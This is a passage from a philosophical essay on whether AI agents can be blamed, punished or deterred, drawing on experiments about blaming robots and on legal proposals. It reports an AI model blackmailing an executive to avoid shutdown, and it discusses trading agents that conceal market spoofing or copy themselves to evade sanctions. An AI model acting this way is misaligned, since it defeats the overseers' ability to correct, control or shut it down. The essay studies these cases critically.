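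The new question can't entirely replace the old one. Whether the hospital should rely on an agent's account of its reasons depends on whether the account is true. Whether it is fair to let a grieving family direct their anger at the agent depends partly on whether the agent can understand that anger. Darwall would add that the good effects of blaming someone are the wrong kind of reason for blaming her. Scolding a punctual clerk for lateness may make the whole office more punctual, but she is still not to blame. Behdadi and Munthe's approach would succeed if people could use it to settle cases like these without asking what the agent understands. It seems more likely to help them identify which facts about the agent matter for which decision.

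### Standing that only people confer

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Enzo Fenoglio (2026) denies that any facts about a machine could establish that a community can address it. Fenoglio argues that people and language models do communicate, but that people carry all of the responsibility. People decide whether an output is correct and bear the consequences of acting on it, and the output has no standing until somebody takes it up. On this view, an agent's false statement about a refund is wrong, but it isn't the agent's mistake, because the agent never committed itself to anything.

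The argument rests on the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of language, in which to assert something is to undertake a commitment, and others keep track of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to claim. If a plumber tells you that the boiler is safe, you may rely on his word, ask how he knows, and hold it against him when the boiler leaks. Fenoglio concludes that undertaking a commitment is a matter of one's position among people who can challenge and sanction one another. He writes that "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". Similarly, skill at football does not make someone a member of a team. Fenoglio counts the experiments on models' self-knowledge as evidence about causes inside the system, which does not change its position, though this is easier to forget as models become more capable.

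If people confer standing, they might be able to confer it on a machine. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do so, and rules out only that a machine could earn standing by its own performance. That is a narrower claim than his confident tone about responsibility suggests. It also brings back the problem of the sow. The court at Savigny gave her a kind of standing when it charged her, heard evidence and imposed a sentence, but she had no ability to use it.

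Communities can also withhold standing wrongly. In the slave states of the American South, courts punished enslaved people for crimes but would not hear their testimony against white people. An enslaved witness who said what she had seen had made an assertion, and had excellent grounds for it, even if the court did not recognise it. Explaining why the court was wrong requires mentioning her abilities, such as observing, remembering and giving reasons. If abilities can show that a community should have granted somebody standing, then evidence of abilities is relevant, even if it doesn't confer standing by itself.

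It is unclear what Fenoglio would accept as a refutation. An agent might remind a customer that he had agreed to a delivery date, ask for proof when he denies it, and withdraw its own claim when he provides some. This looks a lot like keeping score. Fenoglio would reply that the exchange counts for something only because people take it up, and he openly says he designed the criterion so that no benchmark could meet it. His thesis therefore depends entirely on the theory of meaning behind it. A critic would do better to attack the step from "meaning needs a social practice" to "only the human side can take part in one" than to produce a more impressive machine.

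### Who receives the complaint

Most of these accounts assume that whoever hears a complaint will still be there next week, but the copy of the model that answers the man's wife lasts only as long as her call. During the call, it could look up the missed scan, see that her husband was in intensive care, admit that moving him was wrong, ask the consultant for an urgent appointment and search the list for other patients in the same position. A car that won't start can do none of this. By Wallace's standard or Darwall's, these responses would be some evidence that she is addressing something and not just venting.

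Suppose the patient then makes the agent promise never to do this to anyone again. The copy she is talking to can write her complaint in the file, and the next copy may read it and check why patients were absent. But the next copy would have read the old, cruel note just as readily. The clinic could test whether the next copy takes her complaint as a reason or merely as another instruction. It could see whether the copy extends the lesson to a deaf patient who missed a phone call, and whether it questions a spiteful complaint that someone planted in the file.

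The developer could also collect thousands of such complaints and retrain the model on them. This might prevent more harm than any conversation, but it clearly takes the objective stance, since the engineers would alter the model without addressing the complaints to it. If the complainant wants a lasting promise, she needs one from whoever controls the model's file and training.

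## How people blame machines in experiments

The wife's complaint to the clinic's agent is ordinary behavior. Psychologists were studying how people blame machines well before people could converse with language models. Their experiments show how observers assign blame, but not whether they should.

### The robot that withheld a prize

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) introduced 40 undergraduates, one at a time, to a robot called Robovie. It talked about bonsai trees, complimented the student's shoes and then ran a game. The student had two minutes to find items from a list of 20 and would win $20 for finding seven. Robovie wrongly told her that she had found only five.

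*Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) gives the script for the robot, Robovie. If a student objected, Robovie could answer that it never made mistakes like that. If she asked for the experimenter, it could say there was no need, because "I'm the one responsible". Some students accused Robovie of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

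In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On average they held it less accountable than a person who did the same thing, but more accountable than a vending machine that kept their change.

The 65% is hard to interpret. Robovie had claimed responsibility, and some students may have just believed it. They had also just lost a $20 prize because of Robovie, whereas they only imagined the person and the vending machine, and a vending machine that keeps your change usually costs you much less than $20. One student compared forgiving Robovie to forgiving a dog for getting mud on the furniture, because you would tell yourself it was just a dog. That sounds more like exempting the robot than holding it to account.

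Another problem is that a person at a computer in a nearby office was controlling Robovie. The interviewers told the students this, but the manual lists the disclosure after the accountability ratings. It would be useful to know how many students would have given the same rating again after learning this.

### Humans and robots in the same dilemma

Experimenters can compare the standards people apply to machines and to each other by describing one act and changing only who did it. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two such experiments, conducted online with 316 people in total, in which the agent could sacrifice one person to save several others. People expected a robot to make the sacrifice more than they expected a human to, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz later found parallel patterns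 of blame in the United States and Japan (*Blaming the Reluctant Robot*).

One explanation is that people focus on outcomes when they judge machines and more on intentions when they judge humans. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports this conclusion from a set of over 80 randomized experiments. If that is right, blaming a machine is rather different from resenting a person, since someone who blames a robot only because several people died isn't reacting to any ill will on its part.

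But people judge a robot's rescue by the victims' innocence as well as by the number of lives saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, about a rescue in which the agent couldn't avoid the choice by doing nothing. Participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim of an accident than of a robot that rescued the two people who had caused it.

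Studies of driving also disagree about whether machines get more blame than people. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Awad and co-workers found that when a human and an automated driver sharing a car both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. Franklin and co-workers found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation they tested. So it seems unlikely that people have a single attitude to machines that one experiment could measure.

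### What people think the machine knew

Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart suspected that people blame machines because they ascribe guilty states of mind to them. In their experiment, each of 513 participants judged either a human, a group such as a company, or an AI-driven robot that knowingly risked causing substantial harm. Participants ascribed fairly similar levels of blame and mental states to all three.

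People might say that a robot "knew" the risk without meaning it literally, so Kneer and Stuart also let participants say that it knew only in a metaphorical sense. Participants were generally unwilling to choose that option. This is better evidence than an ordinary rating, but it doesn't establish what they believed. For example, a driver may insist that her satnav really thinks she is in the river when she means only that it has her position wrong.

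### An AI that hacks bank accounts

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments about an AI system that makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. In the second experiment, 159 people each read one of three versions of the story, which differed in who had decided what. They then rated the AI and the user separately for blame, from 0 to 100.

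| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI decided to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decided both to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 |

The AI hacked the accounts in every version, but people blamed it much more when it had chosen that method itself. This counts against the view that people judge machines only by outcomes and, to some extent, against Gogoshin's claim that blame can respond only to behaviour. Gogoshin could reply that choosing a method is also behaviour, so a cleaner test would keep the choice the same and vary only the reason for it.

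Whether the AI had also chosen the goal did not affect how much people blamed it. An AI that wanted money to gain power got about as much blame as one that carried out a harmless request badly, although most people would probably think the first was worse if it were a person.

In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. A human who decided to hack scored 94 for blame, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision. A human who hacked on instructions scored 87, compared with 47 for the AI. Stuart and Kneer also found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision about farming. People may assume that an AI couldn't have refused, or at least not as easily as a human.

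### Whether the makers and users get less blame

If people blame the machine, they may blame the humans behind it less. The evidence for this is better for users than for developers.

In their fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, participants gave the tool 79 for blame, the model 70 and the user 28. The user had scored 50 when the story treated the AI as one thing, although he had acted the same way. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. A company could presumably exploit this by describing its product as a long list of components. However, the user's two scores come from separately recruited groups, with average ages of about 38 and 45, so someone should repeat the comparison with participants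 assigned to the two descriptions at random.

The fourth experiment added a developer who had either skipped the security tests or ignored their results. People rated the developer as highly causal. In the version where the AI chose to hack, adding the developer reduced the ratings for the user, even though the story now also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised. The ratings for the AI hardly changed.

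Comparing the two versions is more relevant to how blaming the AI affects blame for the developer, since that result only shows how a developer's presence affects blame for the AI. The AI's blame was 49 when it hacked on instructions and 68 when it chose to, while the developer's blame didn't differ significantly. So people seem able to blame an AI more without blaming its developer less. But the developer's failing also differed between the versions, which could have hidden an effect. Nguyen and colleagues summarise a study by Lima and co-workers in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines and expected the developers to pay more.

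Nguyen and colleagues asked where the blame goes when people can no longer give it to the machine. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four stories, which involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful diet plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The jurors first learned to look for fault by asking whether a party had been careless, whether the harm would have happened without it, and whether the harm was foreseeable. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI.

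Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one. They faulted it in 40% of verdicts on the manuscript and 37% on the deleted data, but only 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the diet. The company's own conduct had contributed to the harm only in the first two stories, so some of the fault jurors gave the AI may have been a way of blaming the company. One juror assigned the AI 35% for deleting the files but added that it could do so only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". Another gave it 65% because it hadn't checked with anyone first, and didn't blame the company separately.

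The experimenters then told the jurors that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had begun with the same verdict on the leaked manuscript, giving the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. They revised it in different ways:

- One moved the AI's whole share to the company, which then had 55%.
- One scaled up everybody else's share, giving the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%.
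- One gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company ended up with less than it started with.

How often blame "leaked" to the victim or the user depends on which of the first two revisions we treat as normal. If the company should take the AI's whole share, blame leaked in 71 of 97 verdicts (73%). But it was also reasonable for the second juror to keep the same proportions among the three remaining parties, which means multiplying each share by 100/(100 − *a*), where *a* is the AI's original share. By that standard, blame leaked in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%).

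The lower figure is the better evidence that removing the AI changed how jurors compared the other parties. Even that figure could be too high, because people who do the same task twice rarely give exactly the same answers. A control group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list would show how much of the change was just inconsistency. The experiment also can't show that the option of blaming the AI reduced blame for the company, because the shares had to add up to 100% and any fault given to the AI had to reduce someone else's share.

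### Blaming the machine to clear oneself

Unlike the mock jurors, a manager whose department installed the AI might gain by blaming it. Dong and Bocian (2024) reported a self-interest bias, in which people attributed moral responsibility to an AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. An and Du cite this work as evidence that people use language models' moral judgments to feel less responsible themselves.

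In most of the experiments above, people judged harms they had played no part in, so the results may underestimate how readily a user or an operator would blame the machine. If the clinic's manager says the agent was at fault for moving the man in intensive care, we should give her opinion less weight than a stranger's. She could still be right, because she may know that the agent ignored an instruction she gave it, which a stranger wouldn't know.

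An experiment could separate bias from better knowledge by giving operators and bystanders the same information about a mishap, assigning the roles at random, and making the operators pay part of the loss. If the operators still blamed the machine more than the bystanders did, their role would be affecting their judgment. It would also help to ask the operators again after telling them that they won't have to pay, no matter what they answer.

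### What a blame rating records

A high rating on a blame scale may not mean that someone holds the machine morally accountable. People say the brakes were to blame for a crash when they mean only that the brakes caused it, and they swear at printers because they are annoyed. To interpret these results properly, we need experiments in which causal judgment, annoyance and moral blame would produce different answers.

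Carro and Lagnado had participants rate cause and blame on separate scales, which helps to tell the two apart. When the user ordered the hack, participants thought the theft would have been about as unlikely without him as without the AI, yet they blamed him far more. Their blame therefore didn't reflect only how much the theft depended on each of them. They also rated him as more of a cause than the AI, by 82 to 62, but people tend to see wrongdoers as more of a cause, so that rating may partly reflect blame.

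Annoyance is a more serious worry for the Robovie study, in which the students had lost a prize. The script called for a second experimenter to step in if a student raised her voice in anger. The researchers could have tested for this by interviewing bystanders who watched the game but lost nothing, or by changing the size of the prize. If students had blamed Robovie much more over $20 than over 20 cents for the same false statement, made in the same way, the difference would have suggested frustration with the loss. Annoyance is less likely to explain the ratings in studies that use written stories, though people may also judge imaginary cases less carefully.

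A good way to test whether people literally blame a robot is to give them an excuse for its behaviour afterwards. Suppose participants blame a robot for knocking someone over, then learn that a faulty sensor had shown it an empty corridor. If they now blame it less, they are treating it as something that can have an excuse and not merely as a cause, since its part in causing the fall hasn't changed. If they say that robots can't have excuses because they aren't to blame for anything, they probably meant their first rating figuratively.

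Experimenters could also hide what sort of agent they are asking about. Aharoni and co-workers hid the source of moral reasoning in their modified Moral Turing Test, though participants did better than chance when later asked to identify it. A blame study could describe an act and the agent's reasons, collect ratings, then reveal that the agent was a machine and collect ratings again. Any change in the ratings would be due to what people believe about machines.

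Differences between ratings are also more informative than their size. In Carro and Lagnado's story, a user who merely asked an AI to make money scored 50 out of 100 for blame. Participants may have thought he was careless, but some may have put the slider near the middle because they weren't sure.

### From ratings to deserved blame

None of these experiments can show that a machine deserves blame. Most of the students could be wrong about Robovie, just as the villagers of Savigny agreed about the sow and were wrong. Even someone who thinks a community's practice settles who is responsible can't get a clear answer from the experiments, because most of the mock jurors assigned the AI no fault in either story, and those who did blame it disagreed about whether it was independent of the company.

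Carro and Lagnado asked the 50 people in their first experiment to explain their ratings, which gives some evidence of the standards behind people's blame. About 26% of the explanations mentioned intention or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% the breaking of a norm. Philosophers ask about much the same things. Blame based on these standards is open to correction, because a person who blames an AI for harm they think it foresaw may be wrong that it foresaw it.

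In a story, the experimenter can write that the AI decided to hack the accounts, and readers have no reason to doubt it. The same 50 people rated the AI's ability to foresee the outcome at 68 out of 100. With a real agent, somebody would have to check whether it registered that the money belonged to other people and that they would lose it. If it didn't, people who blamed it for foreseeing the loss would be mistaken by their own standards, and if it did, they would be right about one of the things that would make it blameworthy.

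## Choosing a sanction and judging whether it can work

Suppose the AI that hacked the bank accounts did foresee the loss, and people were right to blame it. Somebody would still have to decide what to do to it. A user could send it an angry message, a court could freeze the account it pays its bills from, or its developer could retrain or delete it. A sanction is a burden that others impose on an agent because of a wrong it did, so not all of these would be sanctions. A developer who withdraws a program before it has hurt anyone isn't sanctioning the program, just as a garage that takes a car off the road because of bad brakes isn't sanctioning the car.

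### What a sanction is for

People give at least five reasons for sanctioning wrongdoers, and each reason assumes a different kind of agent.

On one view, a wrongdoer deserves to suffer or lose something, even if no good comes of it. A man who empties his aunt's savings account would deserve punishment even if he were certain never to do it again. This reason for punishing applies only if the agent is to blame, the burden is bad for it, and the wrongdoer is the one who bears it. Many people who punish for other reasons still treat desert as a limit. In *‘Hard AI Crime’*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) attribute to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart the view that punishment may aim to prevent crime but must not exceed the offender's blameworthiness.

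Deterrence requires an agent that can predict the penalty and treat it as a reason not to act. Fining one agent deters another only if the second learns of the fine and expects the same treatment.

People can also use a sanction to tell the wrongdoer that what she did was wrong. Nerantzi and Sartor contrast this "moral voice" with a mere threat, and cite Hegel's complaint that punishing people only to deter them treats them like dogs. An agent can't understand this message unless it recognizes blame as blame, which requires the same abilities it would need for a community to address it at all.

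Reform requires an agent that can change for the better and will still exist afterwards. A boy who has to help rebuild the greenhouse he smashed may learn how much work he destroyed. Sending him to live in a town without greenhouses would only prevent him from smashing another. Prevention requires only that the agent be dangerous and stoppable, so it applies to burglars, rabid dogs and runaway lifts.

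*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list for artificial agents, but it describes the retributive function as satisfying people's psychological need for justice, which is different from desert. Hanging an innocent man may satisfy a crowd that believes he is guilty, even though he doesn't deserve it.

### Whether punishment requires suffering

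Robert Sparrow argued that a machine that can't suffer can't be responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thought it could be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned the buyers and couldn't predict the weapon's choices, or the commanding officer, whose orders didn't determine them. He then asked whether we could blame the weapon, and answered that we couldn't:

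1. To hold someone responsible is to regard them as an appropriate target of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward.
2. So a machine can be responsible only if it is possible to punish or reward it.
3. Nothing we do to a wrongdoer counts as punishment unless the wrongdoer suffers.
4. No machine that exists or is in prospect can suffer in the relevant way.
5. So no such machine is responsible for what it does.

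Sparrow considered how an army could punish the weapon: it could dock the weapon's wages if it earned any, restrain it, send shocks through the electrodes that detect damage, or destroy it. But a bereaved relative who asked whether the machine had suffered enough wouldn't be satisfied to hear that its gears needed oil or that it could no longer play chess online. Sparrow thought the machine would have to suffer in such a way that, if it turned out to be innocent, we would feel we had seriously wronged it and owed it recompense. Armies want robots so that they don't have to risk soldiers, but losing a machine that could suffer like that would be as bad as losing a soldier.

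It is doubtful that an agent must be able to suffer to be responsible. Suppose somebody secretly gives a man a drug that leaves him permanently unable to suffer. A week later he poisons his brother for an inheritance, understanding exactly what he is doing and that it is wrong. It might be unclear what prison would do to him, but the drug hardly makes him innocent. Sparrow could reply that someone who can't suffer no longer understands what is wrong with killing. That may be true, but then the man is excused because he lacks understanding, as in Véliz's argument that nothing matters to a being without feelings, and not because he can't be punished. Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers supports this. They can suffer, but he thinks it inappropriate to punish them because they don't fully understand what they do, and so can't connect the punishment with the crime.

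Tollon (2019) argues in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* that an agent can be responsible without being punishable. He is replying to Floridi and Sanders, who call some machines moral agents but, as he reads them, reserve responsibility for beings with the right psychological response to punishment. His counterexample is psychopaths, who lack that response and may not be improved by prison. Courts convict them anyway, and the public is safer for it. Tollon thinks we could hold a machine responsible similarly, and that its "punishment" might be reprogramming or shutdown.

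This example doesn't quite support Tollon's conclusion. A psychopath may feel no remorse, but he can hate being in prison, so he can suffer in the sense that Sparrow cares about. Tollon also acknowledges in a note that some people deny that psychopaths are responsible. And a society can confine someone for safety without holding him responsible, as it does when it quarantines a traveller with a dangerous infection. If we switch off a machine only to protect the public, we needn't think it any more responsible than the traveller. The man who poisoned his brother supports the conclusion better, because he is responsible for what he knowingly did, regardless of what anyone can do to him afterwards.

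The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* instead disputes the claim that punishment has to hurt. It imagines future military robots with "machine guilt", an internal state that records that an act was wrong and how serious it was, and causes the robot to revise how it judges such acts. Blame and punishment would produce this state without pain. People may need the pain of guilt to learn, but if robots can learn without it, that is better. The essay concedes that this treatment might not strictly be punishment, since it would do the robot no serious harm. It adds that anyone disappointed by this because they enjoy hurting wrongdoers should question that desire.

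This is a good answer for anyone who punishes to reform, and perhaps for anyone who punishes to communicate, but not for someone who believes offenders should be punished because they deserve it. She doesn't think the offender's loss is a means to anything, and she needn't take pleasure in it.

### The measures available

Floridi and Sanders modelled their measures for bad machines on what communities do to bad people. Monitoring and modifying the machine corresponds to mild censure, moving it to a disconnected part of cyberspace to isolation, and deleting it without a backup to execution. They think it ridiculous to blame software, so they can't mean that the machine deserves any of this. But all three measures can stop a machine from doing more harm, whether or not it is to blame.

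Most of the things we could do to an artificial agent today have some use whatever the agent is like, but they serve the more demanding aims of a sanction only if the agent has further capacities.

| Measure | What it can do with any agent | What it could also do, with the right kind of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Public censure | Warn users and embarrass the developer | Communicate blame, if the agent receives it and understands it |
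| A fine from assets held for the agent | Compensate victims | Deter, if the agent counts the loss beforehand; give it what it deserves, if it is to blame and the loss is bad for it |
| Restriction | Prevent harm while it lasts | Deter or give it what it deserves, on the same conditions as a fine |
| Retraining | Prevent harm, if it works | Reform, if the agent comes to see why the act was wrong |
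| Deletion | Prevent harm, if no copy survives | Deter or give it what it deserves, on the same conditions as a fine |

A newspaper article condemning the clinic's agent would reach the clinic's patients and the developer's investors. The agent would see it only if somebody put it in the agent's notes or the agent found it in a search. Developers might train a later model on the article, but that wouldn't be the model that moved the patient to the back of the list.

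Restriction is a burden to people partly because they mind it. A receptionist who can no longer change appointments without a doctor's signature will probably feel humiliated, whereas the agent may just start asking for signatures. The clinic could test whether the agent has lost anything by offering to restore its old powers in exchange for something else. If the agent consistently accepted extra checks on its other work in return, the restriction would at least frustrate one of its goals. Sparrow would still want to know whether the agent suffered, which this test wouldn't show.

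The prospect of being shut down can affect what a model does. In the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 usually blackmailed the executive who was about to shut it down. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to deter agents by threatening to delete them, because the model responded by trying to stop the shutdown. What counts as deletion also depends on which part of a system is the agent. Ending one session destroys a running copy but leaves the weights untouched.

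### When retraining is a sanction

Developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, but it isn't obvious whether retraining is a sanction or a repair. Imagine two drivers who each knock down a cyclist. One had an eye condition that nobody had noticed, and an optician gives her glasses, which is a repair. The other was texting, and a court sends him on a course. The course is a sanction because it takes away his Saturdays for something he did wrong. It is also supposed to reform him by showing him why texting at the wheel was wrong.

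We can ask similar things about a developer who retrains an agent:

- Would she have done the same if a tester had found the fault before it hurt anyone? If so, she is responding to the fault and not to a wrong.
- Would she have done it even if the agent had a good excuse? A mistake in the hospital's records might excuse the clinic's agent for moving a patient, but she might still train it to check the records twice.
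- Does the retraining cost the agent anything, by its own standards?

Ordinary retraining looks like repair by the first two tests, and nobody has shown that it burdens the agent. But suppose an agent valued making its own decisions, asked its developer to let it keep that value, and then lied to a patient to avoid being overruled. If the developer removed the value because of the lie, the retraining would be a sanction, because it would impose a burden for a wrong. Even so, it would be more like ordering brain surgery for a swindler than sending the driver on a course. The surgery might make him honest, but not by getting him to see what was wrong with swindling.

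Leibo and colleagues suggest that reform may be the most important function of sanctions. They describe a sanction on an AI as corrective feedback that can teach it not to repeat its errors. But engineers also give corrective feedback to a program that mistakes cats for dogs, and we wouldn't call that reform. Feedback amounts to reform only if the agent changes because it has understood something about what it did.

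The Gradient's essay also questions whether punishment would be needed, since people could just tell a robot with machine guilt that it did wrong and let it correct itself. The essay allows that designers might make robots that could deserve punishment but never need it. Whether we punished them would then depend on how much we wanted to keep our existing practice of punishment.

### Deterrence as a cost

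Nerantzi and Sartor propose that the law should try to deter machines instead of trying to blame them. They discuss "hard AI crimes", in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no human is criminally at fault. In their example, a company tells a trading agent to maximise profits, and the agent discovers "spoofing", which means misleading the market by placing large orders it intends to cancel. No human intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. Nerantzi and Sartor think the agent can intend to manipulate the market as a means to profit. But they don't think it can be culpable, because it responds only to self-interested reasons, not moral ones.

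Nerantzi and Sartor take their approach from the economist Gary Becker, who treated criminals as people who weigh what they expect to gain and lose from a crime. Critics replied that real offenders are bad at such calculations and that it is wrong to use people merely as instruments of deterrence. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that neither objection applies to a machine that has no moral rights and is built to maximise a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. They say a sanction on such a machine is a loss for it to take into account in advance and not, strictly speaking, a punishment.

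In their illustration, spoofing earns 10 units, honest trading earns 2, and the chance of detecting spoofing is 0.2. A detected spoofer also loses 2 units of reputation. The expected value of spoofing is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6, so the machine spoofs. If the law adds a sanction of 100 units for detected spoofing, the expected value falls to 0.2 × (−92) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4, and the machine trades honestly.

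More generally, let *G* be how much more the agent gains by breaking the law than by keeping it, *p* the chance of detection as the agent estimates it, and *F* the penalty. The offence is worth *G* − *pF* to the agent, so the penalty deters it only if *F* is greater than *G*/*p*. If the gain is 100 and the chance of detection is 0.2, the penalty must be more than 500. With a penalty of 600, the offence is worth 100 − 0.2 × 600 = −20, and the agent obeys the law. (If it also has to hand back the 100 when it is caught, a penalty of anything over 400 will do.)

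This works only if the agent takes the penalty into account when it chooses. Suppose the company pays fines from its legal budget and the agent considers only trading profits. The agent then sees a gain of 100 and no cost, so even a fine of five million won't deter it. If it counted half of each fine, the penalty would have to be more than 1,000. A regulator could find out how much of a penalty an agent counts by raising the penalty in a simulation and seeing whether the offence becomes rarer.

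The agent might also respond to a penalty by hiding the offence better. Suppose it can reduce the chance of detection to 0.05 by spending 10 to disguise its orders. With a penalty of 600, disguised spoofing is worth 100 − 10 − 0.05 × 600 = 60, while open spoofing is worth −20. The penalty has made concealment the most profitable choice, and it would have to exceed 1,800 to deter disguised spoofing as well. Samiul Huq makes the related point, in a survey of the law on AI crime, that deterring one unlawful strategy doesn't necessarily prevent a system from finding another.

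Nerantzi and Sartor argue against an enormous penalty because courts sometimes accuse the wrong party and because an agent should sometimes break a rule in an emergency. As an imperfect way of allowing for emergencies, they suggest that the machine should break the rule if the benefit outweighs even a stiff penalty. But the machine in their model counts only its user's interests, so it would break the law for a large enough profit but not to save a stranger's life.

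An agent that ruled out anything illegal wouldn't need deterring. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that engineers could build one, but see advantages in an agent that weighs every legal consequence against the benefits of acting. It would need only one decision-making mechanism, and it could also handle cases where private law allows someone to break a contract and pay damages.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, which need not calculate expected utilities before they act. In experiments by Libert and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its behavior in response to a customer's costs but also in response to paraphrasing, so a fine that deterred it under one wording might not deter it under another.

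### Why deterrence doesn't require a grasp of wrong

These calculations don't require the trading agent to know that spoofing is wrong. If a clerical error attached the same penalty to an honest kind of trade that was as profitable and as easy to detect as spoofing, the agent would give up that trade just as readily. A trader who understood the purpose of the law would complain about the error. If the regulator abolished the penalty for spoofing, the agent would go back to spoofing at once, but some human traders would not.

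In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini describe an experiment in which day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late. One explanation is that parents had previously felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, but now saw the fine as the price of extra time. An agent that only ever counted costs couldn't change in this way, because it would have had no such scruple to lose.

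Nerantzi and Sartor don't claim that being deterrable makes an agent a moral agent. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *AI crime* project likewise compares AI agents to children, who may act intentionally without being culpable. It suggests that, unlike with children, people can build deterrence into an AI agent's decision-making in advance. Deterrents such as electric fences also work on animals that aren't morally accountable, so a change in an agent's behaviour in response to a penalty is no evidence that the agent is accountable.

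### Agents with money, and agents that copy themselves

Nobody can fine an agent that owns nothing. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", named after the fund that a Roman slave-owner could give a slave to do business with. The owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. Similarly, the law could require an artificial agent to have registered capital or insurance to cover any harm it causes. This would help victims, but a Roman-style limit would also protect the owner. If the fund contained 50,000 and the agent caused 80,000 in damage, the victim would be 30,000 short unless she could claim it from somebody else.

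Leibo and colleagues also cite an argument that property would make AIs deterrable by giving them something to lose. This would work only if the agent acted to keep what it owned. An agent that paid for its own servers might well do so, since it would stop running if its account were empty. Leibo and colleagues are particularly concerned with agents like this, which could go on earning and operating for years after their owners died. They compare them to ships. If a ship causes damage and its owner is out of reach, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim, without having to believe that the ship cares.

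An agent can escape a sanction more easily than a ship can, by copying itself and obtaining new credentials. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a phoenix company, whose owners abandon it with its debts and start again under another name. If an agent cares only whether its project continues, and a new identity costs 30, no penalty it can escape this way will cost it more than 30. With a gain of 100 and a detection rate of 0.2, the offence would still have an expected value of 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 94, however large the official fine.

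Leibo and colleagues describe two kinds of system for preventing this. One gives each agent a permanent identity and a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the rules. A registry could revoke an agent's right to operate, much as medieval courts declared people outlaws, and other agents would then have to refuse to deal with it or risk sanctions themselves. The other defines an agent by its relationships. An agent couldn't trade without a supervisor and an organisation that accepted some responsibility for it, and its copies would inherit any bad reputation.

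Restricting copies of an agent that has committed an offence is sensible as prevention, because they will probably behave like the original, but it is harder to defend as punishment. A copy made before the offence may have the same bad tendencies, but it didn't commit the offence. We wouldn't punish a burglar's twin for the burglary, even if we had good reason to think he was just as dishonest.

Leibo and colleagues say that societies confer personhood to solve practical problems, and that they can confer some parts of it without others. On their view, an AI could have "culpability and contracting without consciousness attribution". A registry can make an agent liable to lose its deposit, but it can't make the agent morally culpable. Leibo and colleagues would ask whether this distinction makes any practical difference. It does, because it affects what officials can honestly tell a victim,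 who may want to know whether the wrongdoer has been punished or a fund has merely paid out.

### What people who work with AI think

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for what an AI system does. They analysed 15 academic papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals (13 technical, seven legal and seven concerned with AI's social side). Two of the conditions they found are "sanction incapacity", where nobody can apply a meaningful sanction to the actor, and "moral incapacity", where the actor lacks the capacities that moral responsibility requires.

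Some of the papers and interviewees said that an AI can't be sanctioned because it isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue, fine or imprison it. Others said that it is a product, not a being that can bear blame. Some interviewees gave no reason for saying that nobody can sanction an AI, whereas the papers that made this claim all gave one. One engineering manager said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". Another interviewee thought it was probably inadequate to punish a machine that couldn't be rehabilitated.

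These interviews show how people in the field think about the problem, but don't establish that they are right. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues recruited the interviewees through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and didn't seek a representative sample. The explanations also describe different kinds of obstacle, since a legislature could make an AI a legal person but couldn't make it understand what it had done.

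*No One to Blame* claims that moral incapacity logically implies sanction incapacity, because a sanction can't work on an actor that can't understand, experience or internalise its consequences. This is plausible for sanctions that aim to give the agent what it deserves or to communicate with it, but not for every sanction. A penalty can change what Nerantzi and Sartor's trading agent does, even though the agent has no moral capacities. One interviewee compared AI to a dog, saying that if a dog bites you, you sue the owner. But the owner can also muzzle the dog or train it not to bite, and neither requires the dog to understand that biting is wrong.

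### When people want to punish a machine anyway

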